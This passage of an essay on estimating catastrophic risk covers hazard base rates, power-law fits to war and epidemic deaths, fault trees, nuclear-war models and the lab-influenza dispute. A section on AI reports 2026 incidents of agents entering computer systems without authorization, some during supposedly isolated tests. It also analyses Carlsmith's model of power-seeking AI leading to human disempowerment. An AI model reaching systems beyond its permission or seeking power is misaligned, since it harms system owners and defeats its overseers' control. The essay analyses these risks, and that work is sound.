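Some natural hazards have happened often enough for scientists to estimate a rate. These are the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, with the chance per century that each implies:

| Event | Average interval in years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
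| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, older estimate | 1.1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, newer estimate | 17,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting lava flow) | 32 million | 1 in 320,000 |
| Supernova | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

The two estimates for eruptions differ by a factor of 65, so even a base rate from geology can be very uncertain. It's also a rate of eruptions, not extinctions. If the newer estimate is right, humanity has lived through about twelve such eruptions in 200,000 years. If each had a 17% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving all twelve, so the true chance per eruption is probably lower. The largest eruption of the past two million years, Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities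 in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Astronomers can improve on the base rate for asteroids because they have found 95% of those at least 1 km across and know their paths. From the table, the chance that an asteroid of this size will hit the Earth in a given century is 1 in 5,000, but ÓhÉigeartaigh gives 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. If only the undiscovered 5% could hit the Earth in that time, the chance should be about a twentieth of the base rate, or 1 in 100,000, which is close to the published figure.

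Estimates of extinction from asteroids vary more. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, contrasts Ord's 1 in a million per century with Jean-Marc Salotti's 1 in 300 million, which is based on the record of impacts on the Moon. Stern trusts Salotti's number more because it comes from a frequency. But 1 in 300 million per century means one such impact every 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, so Salotti must be counting much larger asteroids than those in the table. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Salotti for the view that some people would survive an asteroid like the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out. Ord and Salotti therefore probably disagree more about how large an asteroid must be to kill everyone than about how often asteroids hit.

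### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

No war or epidemic has come close to killing everyone, but many have killed thousands of people and a few have killed tens of millions. A tail model is a statistical distribution that researchers fit to the larger events on record, and then use to estimate the chance of events far larger still. The most common one is the power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (u / x)^α, for x ≥ u

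X is the number of deaths in an event, u is the threshold above which the model applies, and α is the tail exponent. If α is 0.5, raising the death toll 100-fold makes events at least that deadly one-tenth as common, whether the toll rises from 10,000 to a million or from 10 million to a billion. A smaller α means huge events are more common.

Some papers report α, some report 1 + α and some report ξ = 1/α, which are three conventions for the same quantity. All the exponents below are α.

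Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates how strange power laws are by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The average height in a random sample would stay low for a long time, until a single giant raised it drastically.

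To fit α, researchers choose a threshold and use the n events above it:

α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

In an invented example with a threshold of one million deaths, five events killed 1.5, 2, 4, 10 and 60 million people. The natural logarithms of these tolls, in millions, add up to 8.88, so α is 5 / 8.88 = 0.56. Without the largest event, α would be 0.84, and the chance that an event with a million deaths reaches five billion would be about a tenth as high. The standard error is roughly α/√n, so even a moderately precise fit requires dozens of events.

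To extrapolate, suppose a category produces two events per century that each kill at least a million people, and α is 0.5. The chance that any one of them kills at least five billion is (1/5,000)^0.5, or 1.4%, so the chance of such an event in a century is about 2.8%. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires the probability that the survivors die out, which no historical data can provide.

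### Published fits

Clauset used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to estimate a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths. The estimate combines the distribution of war sizes with the rate at which wars start. A power law with an exponent of 0.53 fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and new wars started at a steady average rate of one every 1.91 years.

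Clauset also estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, according to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. There were 51 wars above the threshold in 181 years, or 0.28 a year, and the chance that any given one reaches a billion deaths is (7,061 / 1,000,000,000)^0.53, or 0.19%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.05% a year, which implies a median wait of about 1,320 years. Nautilus also reports a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years, but a steady rate with this median would give 19%. The 5% may describe uncertainty about the fitted model rather than the chance of the event.

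*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzes 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and estimates an exponent of about 0.67. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports exponents between 0.54 and 0.64 for three other war datasets, and 0.48 for deaths from disasters of all kinds.

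Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. They fitted the model to those that killed more than about 200,000 and found an exponent of 0.62. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data with a threshold of 33,000 deaths and found an exponent of 0.34.

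Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, took power-law exponents from earlier research, 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons and 0.41 for war. They assumed one biological attack a year, with a chance of 5,000,000,000^−0.5, or 0.0014%, of killing more than five billion people. They guessed that 10% of attacks that deadly would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an annual risk of 1.4 in a million. For biological warfare, they assumed a new war every two years and guessed that bioweapons would be responsible for 10% of wars with more than five billion deaths. With the same 10% chance of extinction, the annual risk is 0.5 in a million.

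They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, because their formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, and most recorded attacks killed nobody. The main report they rely on lists 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents since 1972, and apparently only two were fatal. If they had assumed one fatal attack every twenty years, their estimate for terrorism would be a twentieth as large. But they point out that models based on history miss what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced bioweapons much easier to build. Their estimates are far below Ord's 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics.

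The last column of the next table shows what each exponent implies for an event that has already killed a million people:

| Events | Source | Tail exponent | Chance of reaching 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | Clauset | 0.53 | 1.1% |
| Armed conflicts since AD 1 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| Wars from 1820 to 1997 | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.41 | 3.0% |
| Biological and chemical terrorism | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.5 | 1.4% |
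| Epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 0.51% |
| The same epidemics | Corral | 0.34 | 5.5% |

This table does not support ranking war against disease. A large epidemic is either about a sixth as likely as a large war to reach five billion deaths or about 17 times as likely, depending on which pair of rows you compare, even though both epidemic rows use the same outbreaks.

### How far the answer can move

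Adding 0.1 to the exponent α cuts the chance of going from one million deaths to five billion by a factor of 2.3. If the extrapolation starts from a single death, as it does for biological attacks, the factor is more than nine. An assessor should therefore start from the largest events that are still numerous enough to count. For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Raising ξ from one standard error below that estimate to one above lowers α, which is 1/ξ, from 0.91 to 0.47, and raises the chance of going from one million deaths to five billion by a factor of 43.

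The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Corral shows that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the epidemics about as well as a power law. Samples he simulated from it were indistinguishable from the real data. But with his fitted values, the log-normal gives an epidemic with a million deaths about a 0.27% chance of reaching five billion, roughly a twentieth of the 5.5% chance under his power law.

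Distributions with thinner tails give far smaller estimates. Beard and colleagues mention a study that assumes an exponential distribution for deaths in influenza pandemics. If pandemics above a million deaths exceeded that threshold by ten million on average, an exponential model would put the chance of one killing five billion people at around 1 in 10²¹⁷. Choosing that model effectively rules out such a pandemic before anyone looks at the data. Beard and colleagues also quote a researcher who concluded that the probability of severe solar storms lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

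An ordinary power law also has no maximum, so it gives some probability to a war that kills 20 billion people. With an exponent below 1, as in all the fits above, the average number of deaths is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this in both papers by converting each death toll Y to

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

where L is the smallest toll they include and H is the world's population. For most events Z is almost the same as Y, but it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fit the tail to Z and then convert the result back, so no event can kill more people than exist.

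With the exponent estimated for epidemics and a population of 7.7 billion, the cap lowers the chance that an epidemic with a million deaths reaches five billion from 0.51% to 0.38%. Without the cap, the chance of at least 7.7 billion deaths is 0.39%, which could be read as the chance that everyone dies. With the cap, that chance is exactly zero, because Z would have to be infinite. The difference comes entirely from how the formula bends the curve near the maximum, where there are no events to check it against. Tail models are therefore much better suited to global catastrophes than to extinction.

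Historical records can also be incomplete. Corral notes that the epidemic data contain only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000, presumably because historians missed many medieval epidemics. He got a similar exponent, 0.33, from the 50 outbreaks between 1485 and 2000, but warns that those data may be just as incomplete.

Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust old death tolls for population growth. In Cirillo and Taleb's conflict data, wars with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. After they scaled every war's death toll to today's population, the interval fell to 35 years. Scaling makes sense if the threshold for a catastrophe is a share of humanity, such as 10%. Clauset objects that scaling implies a war in Yemen would become deadlier whenever Canada's population grew.

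### Has the rate changed?

All of these models assume that the future resembles the past, but many people think war has become rarer since 1945. Clauset tested whether the risk had changed by simulating histories in which it stayed constant. He defined a large war as one with more than 26,625 battle deaths, and the real record has only five of these from 1940 to 2003. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one period of that length or longer had five or fewer large wars, so the recent lack of large wars could easily be luck. The recent pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically convincing evidence that the risk has fallen.

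This doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. Nuclear deterrence could have made large wars less likely, or left them about as likely but far deadlier, and sixty years of data is too little to tell which. Anyone who wants to raise or lower the base rate because of deterrence needs an argument about how deterrence works.

Past events could understate or overstate the present biological risk. Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim, who thinks that travel, crowded cities and factory farms may have made severe pandemics more likely than they were in the past. They also cite Ron Fouchier, who argues that laboratory safety has improved, so old accident rates overstate the present risk.

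### The anthropic shadow

Humans can't find in their own past any event that would have prevented them from existing, however likely such an event was. For example, if an asteroid had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to record the impact. Researchers call this gap in the evidence the anthropic shadow.

The size of the effect depends on how deadly the events are. If they happen at random at a steady rate, and each has a probability q of killing everyone, then survivors will on average find

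recorded rate = true rate × (1 − q)

The record shows only a tenth of the true rate for events that are fatal 90% of the time, but 98% of it for events that are fatal 2% of the time, so the second kind needs almost no correction. Going by the Metaculus forecasts, nuclear war is closer to the second kind.

The same concern applies to the survival bound. A species may need a long time to develop science. If so, anyone able to study the question would belong to a species with a long history, even if most such species died young. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long it takes a species to produce scientific observers.

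In the simplest model, the crucial step is equally likely to happen in any year, and the bias is small. Even if the step is extremely unlikely, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, if extinction rates were high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly be those that developed it unusually fast, so their scientists would look back on a history much shorter than 200,000 years.

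The bound fails only if science almost never arrives early. In the most extreme model, science always takes the same amount of time to arrive. If that time were nearly 200,000 years, we could learn nothing about the extinction rate from humanity's survival, because any species with scientists would have survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million, which seems to be a slip). Anyone who uses this model to defend a risk that high has to accept that humanity was that lucky to survive, but deny that science could have arrived early by luck. Archaeologists have also found art and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas modern behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years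 ago. If the timing varied that much between human groups, it probably wasn't fixed.

Another reply is to use evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. The Moon would have its craters even if humans had died out, and the extinction rates of other mammals don't depend on human luck either. If humans had survived the Toba eruption only by a fluke, other great apes should have suffered badly too, but most of them show no sign of a population crash at the time.

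### Near misses

Survivors can also study disasters that almost happened. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's proposal to count such near misses, using the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4% a year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no strikes, in which case a simple count would give a rate of zero.

Counting the asteroids that pass close by can supply the missing information. Suppose that 40 of them came within ten Earth radii of the Earth's centre during that century, and none hit. The Earth fills one hundredth of the area of a target that size, so ignoring gravity, 40 passes correspond to 0.4 expected strikes per century, or a 0.4% chance of a strike each year, which is the correct rate.

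This works because geometry gives the chance that a near miss could have been a hit. Nobody knows the equivalent chance for a nuclear crisis. With five serious crises in 80 years, a 1% chance of war in each would give a risk of about 0.06% a year, while a 30% chance would give about 1.9%. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the lower figure for a rough comparison. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most conservative ceiling for all natural risks. But Kennedy's odds were only one person's judgement, and we can't tell whether he was right from the crisis ending peacefully.

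A near miss can also be evidence of safety. If an operator recognises a false alarm and a second check confirms it, the safeguards have worked, and it would be wrong to count the incident as half a war. To weigh the incident properly, an assessor has to build a chain of conditional probabilities, estimating how likely each remaining safeguard was to fail if the earlier ones had failed.

### AI incidents in 2026

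Past events have helped little in estimating the risk from AI. Beard and colleagues found that every source in their review that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Roman Yampolskiy used past AI failures to predict future ones but didn't produce a probability.

The record of AI incidents grew in 2026, when AI developers disclosed several in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reached real computer systems without authorization. Some happened during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

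These incidents put the base rate of agents getting into systems they have no permission to enter above zero. Estimates based on the assumption that this would happen only in thought experiments need revising. If developers reported every incident along with the number of agent runs, others could calculate a rate per run and see whether it rises as agents become more capable.

Estimating the rate of catastrophe from the rate of unauthorized access also requires the probability p that an incident leads to a global catastrophe. Suppose there have been four incidents and none led to one. The chance of that is (1 − p)⁴, which is 10% when p is 44%, so four incidents rule out only values of p that hardly anyone believes. Lowering the upper limit on p to 1 in 1,000 by the same test would take about 2,300 incidents without a catastrophe, and they would all have to resemble the future incidents that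 matter. They may not, because future agents will probably be more capable and their developers may also have better safeguards.

A tail model doesn't help here either, since fitting a distribution of deaths requires events that caused deaths. Deciding what counts as one incident is also hard. If a thousand copies of the same model break into one company during one test, that is closer to one event than to a thousand. The public record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so a rise in the count could come from better monitoring.

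Someone who already expects AI systems to escape human control could reasonably treat the incidents as a sign that one early step is easier than sceptics thought. A sceptic could reply that people detected the intrusions and that all the later steps remain hypothetical. Counting the incidents isn't enough to settle this, because the two sides disagree about what would have to happen next.

### The doomsday argument

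The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate the risk of extinction without any information about hazards. Beard and colleagues credit it to Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie. It treats the present as a random point in human history, which gives a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of that history. If we are, the future is at most 1/39 as long as the past. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so that is at most about 5,100 years. This matches one published result, a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years. Another version of the argument gives a 20% chance of extinction in the next century.

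The doomsday argument is controversial, and even if it's sound, it can't help compare risk categories. Its only input is the length of human history so far or, in some versions, the number of people born so far. These figures would be the same whether the main danger were nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so the argument would give the same total risk of extinction.

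## Building a category's probability from its causes

The early steps towards a catastrophe may have happened many times even if the catastrophe never has. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, illustrates this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000. The crash that month happened in four steps: a tyre burst on the runway, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Concorde tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the remaining steps from leaks and fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have grounded the fleet.

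The probability of a whole chain is the product of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This formula is always true, so if the answer is wrong, the mistake is in the numbers or in the choice of steps.

### Fault trees

Most catastrophes could happen in more than one way, and a single chain of events covers only one of them. A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works backwards to its possible causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. An event tree works forwards from one initiating event to its possible outcomes (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Both are tools of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to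 it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale.

Gates join the events in a fault tree. The output of an AND gate happens only if all its inputs do, so the chain formula gives its probability. If the inputs are independent, that is simply P(A) × P(B). The output of an OR gate happens if at least one of its inputs does:

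P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here is a small tree, with invented numbers, for the chance that a pathogen escapes from a laboratory and spreads in a given year. The pathogen gets out if a worker catches it OR someone ships live material they believe is harmless. It then spreads only if monitoring misses the release AND quarantine fails.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
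| Worker infected | assumed | 1% |
| Live material shipped by mistake | assumed | 0.5% |
| **Release** (either of these) | 1% + 0.5% − (1% × 0.5%) | 1.495% |
| Monitoring fails | assumed | 10% |
| Quarantine fails | assumed | 20% |
| **Containment fails** (both of these) | 10% × 20% | 2% |
| **Escape** (release and containment failure) | 1.495% × 2% | 0.03% |

A fault tree also shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the catastrophe. Jahanian's example, an industrial safety system, has seven such combinations, but one of them, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of the total probability. The number of combinations is therefore a poor guide to probability, as is the number of entries in a risk catalogue.

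### Adding a common cause

The table treats all the failures as independent. Suppose instead that the laboratory is badly managed in 5% of years, and that monitoring and quarantine always fail in those years. If they still fail in 10% and 20% of all years, they must fail in only 5.3% and 15.8% of the well-managed ones. The chance that both fail is then

5% + (95% × 5.3% × 15.8%) = 5.8%

instead of 2%, and the chance of an escape rises from 0.03% to 0.09%.

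Bad management would probably cause more releases too. If the chance of a release is 10% in badly managed years but still 1.495% overall, the chance of an escape is 0.51%. That is 17 times the original answer, even though releases, monitoring failures and quarantine failures are each as common as before.

An assessor who knows nothing about common causes can still find an upper limit, because the output of an AND gate can't be more likely than its least likely input. In this tree the limit is 1.495%, which is 50 times the probability calculated by assuming the inputs are independent.

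A Bayesian network represents common causes directly. Management would be a node with arrows to release, monitoring and quarantine, each with a table of probabilities for good and bad years. The network can also update on evidence. If an inspector finds that monitoring has failed this year, the chance that the laboratory is badly managed rises from 5% to 50%, and the chance that quarantine would fail rises from 20% to 58%. In the original tree, the chance of quarantine failure would have stayed at 20%.

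The drawback is that a Bayesian network needs many more numbers. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is sparse, the results can depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with. As of 2020, they knew of no one who had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly, although others had used one for catastrophic floods in China.

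### Two models of nuclear war

Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war with a chain that covers only crises over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, lists its four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon and full-scale war. A news report, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), gives his inputs for the steps up to nuclear use:

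- events that could start a crisis: 6% a year
- chance that such an event leads to a major crisis: 33%
- chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon: 10% to 50%

These multiply to between 0.2% and 1% a year. An even chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war would halve both figures.

Hellman got the 6% from three events in about fifty years: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three led to a major crisis, which gives the 33%. Multiplying 3/50 by 1/3 gives 1/50, or one crisis in fifty years, so dividing that history into two steps makes the model look more detailed without adding information about the rate. The important disagreement is over what happens once a crisis has begun, and there Hellman had to rely mostly on his reading of the events of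 1962.

Hellman acknowledges that a model of Cuban crises alone gives only a lower bound on the total risk. In his later chapter he puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year, which would mean a 57% chance over an 85-year lifetime. Some of his suggested inputs are very rough. For example, in 1999 a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it could lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests a starting estimate of 50% for the chance that the British general would have obeyed, based on a sample of two generals, one of whom thought the risk was worth taking.

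*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the nuclear risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is about 1.1% a year before the war and 17% a year during it.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. The model excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. A launch happens only if the false alarm passes several checks and reaches the president, who then decides to launch before the supposed attack would arrive.

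The model assumes that both satellites and radar have to indicate an attack in calm periods, but that one of them can be enough during a crisis. A crisis is therefore a common cause of several failures, like bad management in the laboratory example, because it weakens the checks when leaders are most ready to believe in an attack. Barrett and colleagues also include cases where one side mistakes nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other.

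Their false alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. They drew partly on Hellman for the chance of a crisis, and on expert surveys and earlier models for nuclear terrorism. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues concede that little public data exists on how often alarms reached each level. To allow for this uncertainty, they gave the inputs ranges of possible values and ran the model many times, drawing values at random from those ranges.

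The median result is about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If the risk were constant, the chance of such a war in a century would be about 2% at the low end and almost 100% at the high end. For comparisons with other risks, the mean may be more appropriate than the median. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the overall probability of the event is the mean, 1%. A log-normal curve with the same 90% range as this model has a mean of about 1.8%, twice the reported median.

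Barrett and colleagues also tested a case in which neither country would ever launch on a false alarm in calm times. According to a summary by IEET, a technology think tank, the risk was lower in this case but could still be significant. The model's median is close to Hellman's 1%, but the two estimates aren't independent, since they share some evidence about crises. They also measure different things, because Hellman's later figure is meant to cover every route to a major war.

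### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby thought experiments of this kind were too dangerous. Both sides estimated the risk with the same two-step model:

P(pandemic) = P(laboratory infection) × P(the infection spreads widely, given that it happens)

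Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from four infections recorded over 2,044 laboratory-years in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. They multiplied the resulting rate, 0.2% a year per laboratory, by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread. This put the risk of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does this research. Such a pandemic could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, according to their erratum (2015), which raised the lower figure from 2 million.

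Fouchier told a symposium in December 2014 that he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones. The next month, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he concluded that an infection with onward spread from his laboratory would happen far less than once every 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

Per laboratory-year, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than theirs. The table divides the gap into its parts:

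| What Fouchier changed | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| Counts only viruses, and calculates the rate per worker | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and other precautions | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| **Total for infection** | **2,000** |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 |
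| **Total for onward spread** | **20,000** |

So the gap comes mostly from the chance of spread, especially from two factors of 100. Without those two factors, the estimates would still differ by a factor of 4,000.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) object to nearly every row. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, but that doesn't make the rate for viruses zero. By a standard rule, seeing no cases in n laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3/n, which here is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they started from. They also argue that the recorded rate already reflects vaccines and drugs for many of the pathogens, so Fouchier counts some of the protection twice. They call his factor of 10 for laboratory precautions arbitrary. For reduced shedding, they think a factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic than 100,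 and that it applies only if somebody detects the infection in time.

Their point about detection is the most damaging, because several safeguards fail together if nobody knows that a worker is infected and needs quarantine and treatment. Suppose both factors of 100 apply to 99% of infections, but neither applies to the other 1% because they go unnoticed. The chance of spread would then be about 100 times Fouchier's figure. The safeguards also do little if the virus leaves in a package. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control, staff had sent out material that they wrongly thought was safe.

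Fouchier can fairly say that the American infection rate comes from more ordinary laboratories. His staff worked with airtight cabinets, and a decade of similar studies had produced no recorded infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that the extra precautions deserve some credit, but want impartial assessors to decide how much. Their estimate could be too high for his laboratory.

But no argument of this kind can support a probability as low as Fouchier's, because the argument might be wrong. If there is a one in a million chance that his reasoning fails and their estimate is correct, that chance alone adds about 40 times the risk he calculated.

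One laboratory is also only a small part of the category. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, considered 30 laboratories working for ten years. The chance of at least one infection is 0.03% with Fouchier's infection rate and about 45% with the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that Klotz gave no scientific justification for his changes, and stood by his conclusion that the risk was negligible.

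### How long chains can go wrong

Multiplying many factors can produce a misleadingly small number even if no single factor looks extreme. Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won the next year. Silver got that figure by listing six stages that Trump would have to survive and giving him an even chance at each.

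Yudkowsky has three complaints about such forecasts. People don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome.

A calculation shows how much the first of these matters. Suppose Trump had a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, with a 40% chance of surviving each. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is 11%, not 1.6% (0.5⁶), because each stage he survives is evidence that he is strong.

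The best-known multi-step estimate for AI is by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers AI systems that can make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. He gave a probability for each of six premises about the period to 2070, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

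| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
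| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises can produce an increase that large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the total. Someone who regards the first two premises as already settled would get 9.9% by multiplying the other four numbers.

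Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the report and put the total above 75%. He thinks the conjunctive form of the argument is misleading. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues instead that a good outcome requires many things to go right, and that failure at any one of them could be enough for disaster.

His criticism is a good reason to distrust the form of the argument, but it also applies to his own version. If six steps each have a 70% chance, the risk is 12% when catastrophe needs all six and 88% when safety does. An assessor who gives middling numbers to everything will get a low or a high risk depending only on which outcome they divide into steps. It takes evidence about the steps to reconcile the two versions.

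Some of Yudkowsky's complaints also don't apply to Carlsmith's numbers. They are explicitly conditional, and two of the six are 80% or more, so he wasn't giving even odds to everything. And long chains don't always make estimates too low. In the model of random error from *Surprisingly Rational*, with a 5% chance of miscounting each case, people would judge a 95% step to be 90.5% likely and a 10% step to be 14% likely. Six steps at 95% would then come out too low, at 55% instead of 74%, but three steps at 10% would come out too high, at 0.27% instead of 0.1%.

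The objection about missing routes is harder to answer. Carlsmith's product covers only the catastrophes in which all six premises hold. If a small group used obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, humanity's prospects could be lost even if the fourth premise were false. His 5% therefore estimates the probability of one route and, like Hellman's estimate, is a lower bound for its category if the numbers are right.

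An estimate can also be too high because the assessor has left out something that would have to go wrong. For example, a model that ends with the launch of nuclear missiles needs further steps to give a probability of extinction. As with a category and its parts, the assessor can check the product by estimating the total directly, or in two or three large steps, and comparing the results.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

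Researchers have recently tried to adapt these engineering methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a framework for identifying hazards, tracing how they could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the framework traces these pathways both forwards from features of an AI system and backwards from harm to society. Working backwards could catch pathways that nobody would find by starting from the technology.

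Two of the difficulties described in the framework itself are that AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the classical method assumes analysts can specify most failure modes in advance. This works for a valve, whose failure rate an engineer can estimate from many similar valves under known conditions. But a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and people may use it in ways its developers never tested.

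*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* combines fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. It also uses "key risk indicators", measurements of a system's behaviour that serve as indirect evidence of risk. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps and estimates how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, produced the numbers by estimating what a given score on a cybersecurity test would mean for each step.

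This is more specific than a single probability for "AI risk", and researchers could update individual inputs with better evidence without rebuilding the whole model. But the results describe how much AI adds to the harm from cybercrime. To compare them with the risk from nuclear war or pandemics, researchers would have to add the steps between a cyberattack and a global catastrophe, which have the least data.

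Comparing Carlsmith's estimate with one for another category requires some conversion. His 5% is the chance of an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2070, while Barrett and colleagues estimate the annual chance of an inadvertent nuclear war. At their median of 0.9% a year, the chance of at least one such war in those 49 years is about 36%. Inadvertent nuclear war would match Carlsmith's original estimate if about one in seven such wars caused an existential catastrophe.

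## Asking experts and forecasters

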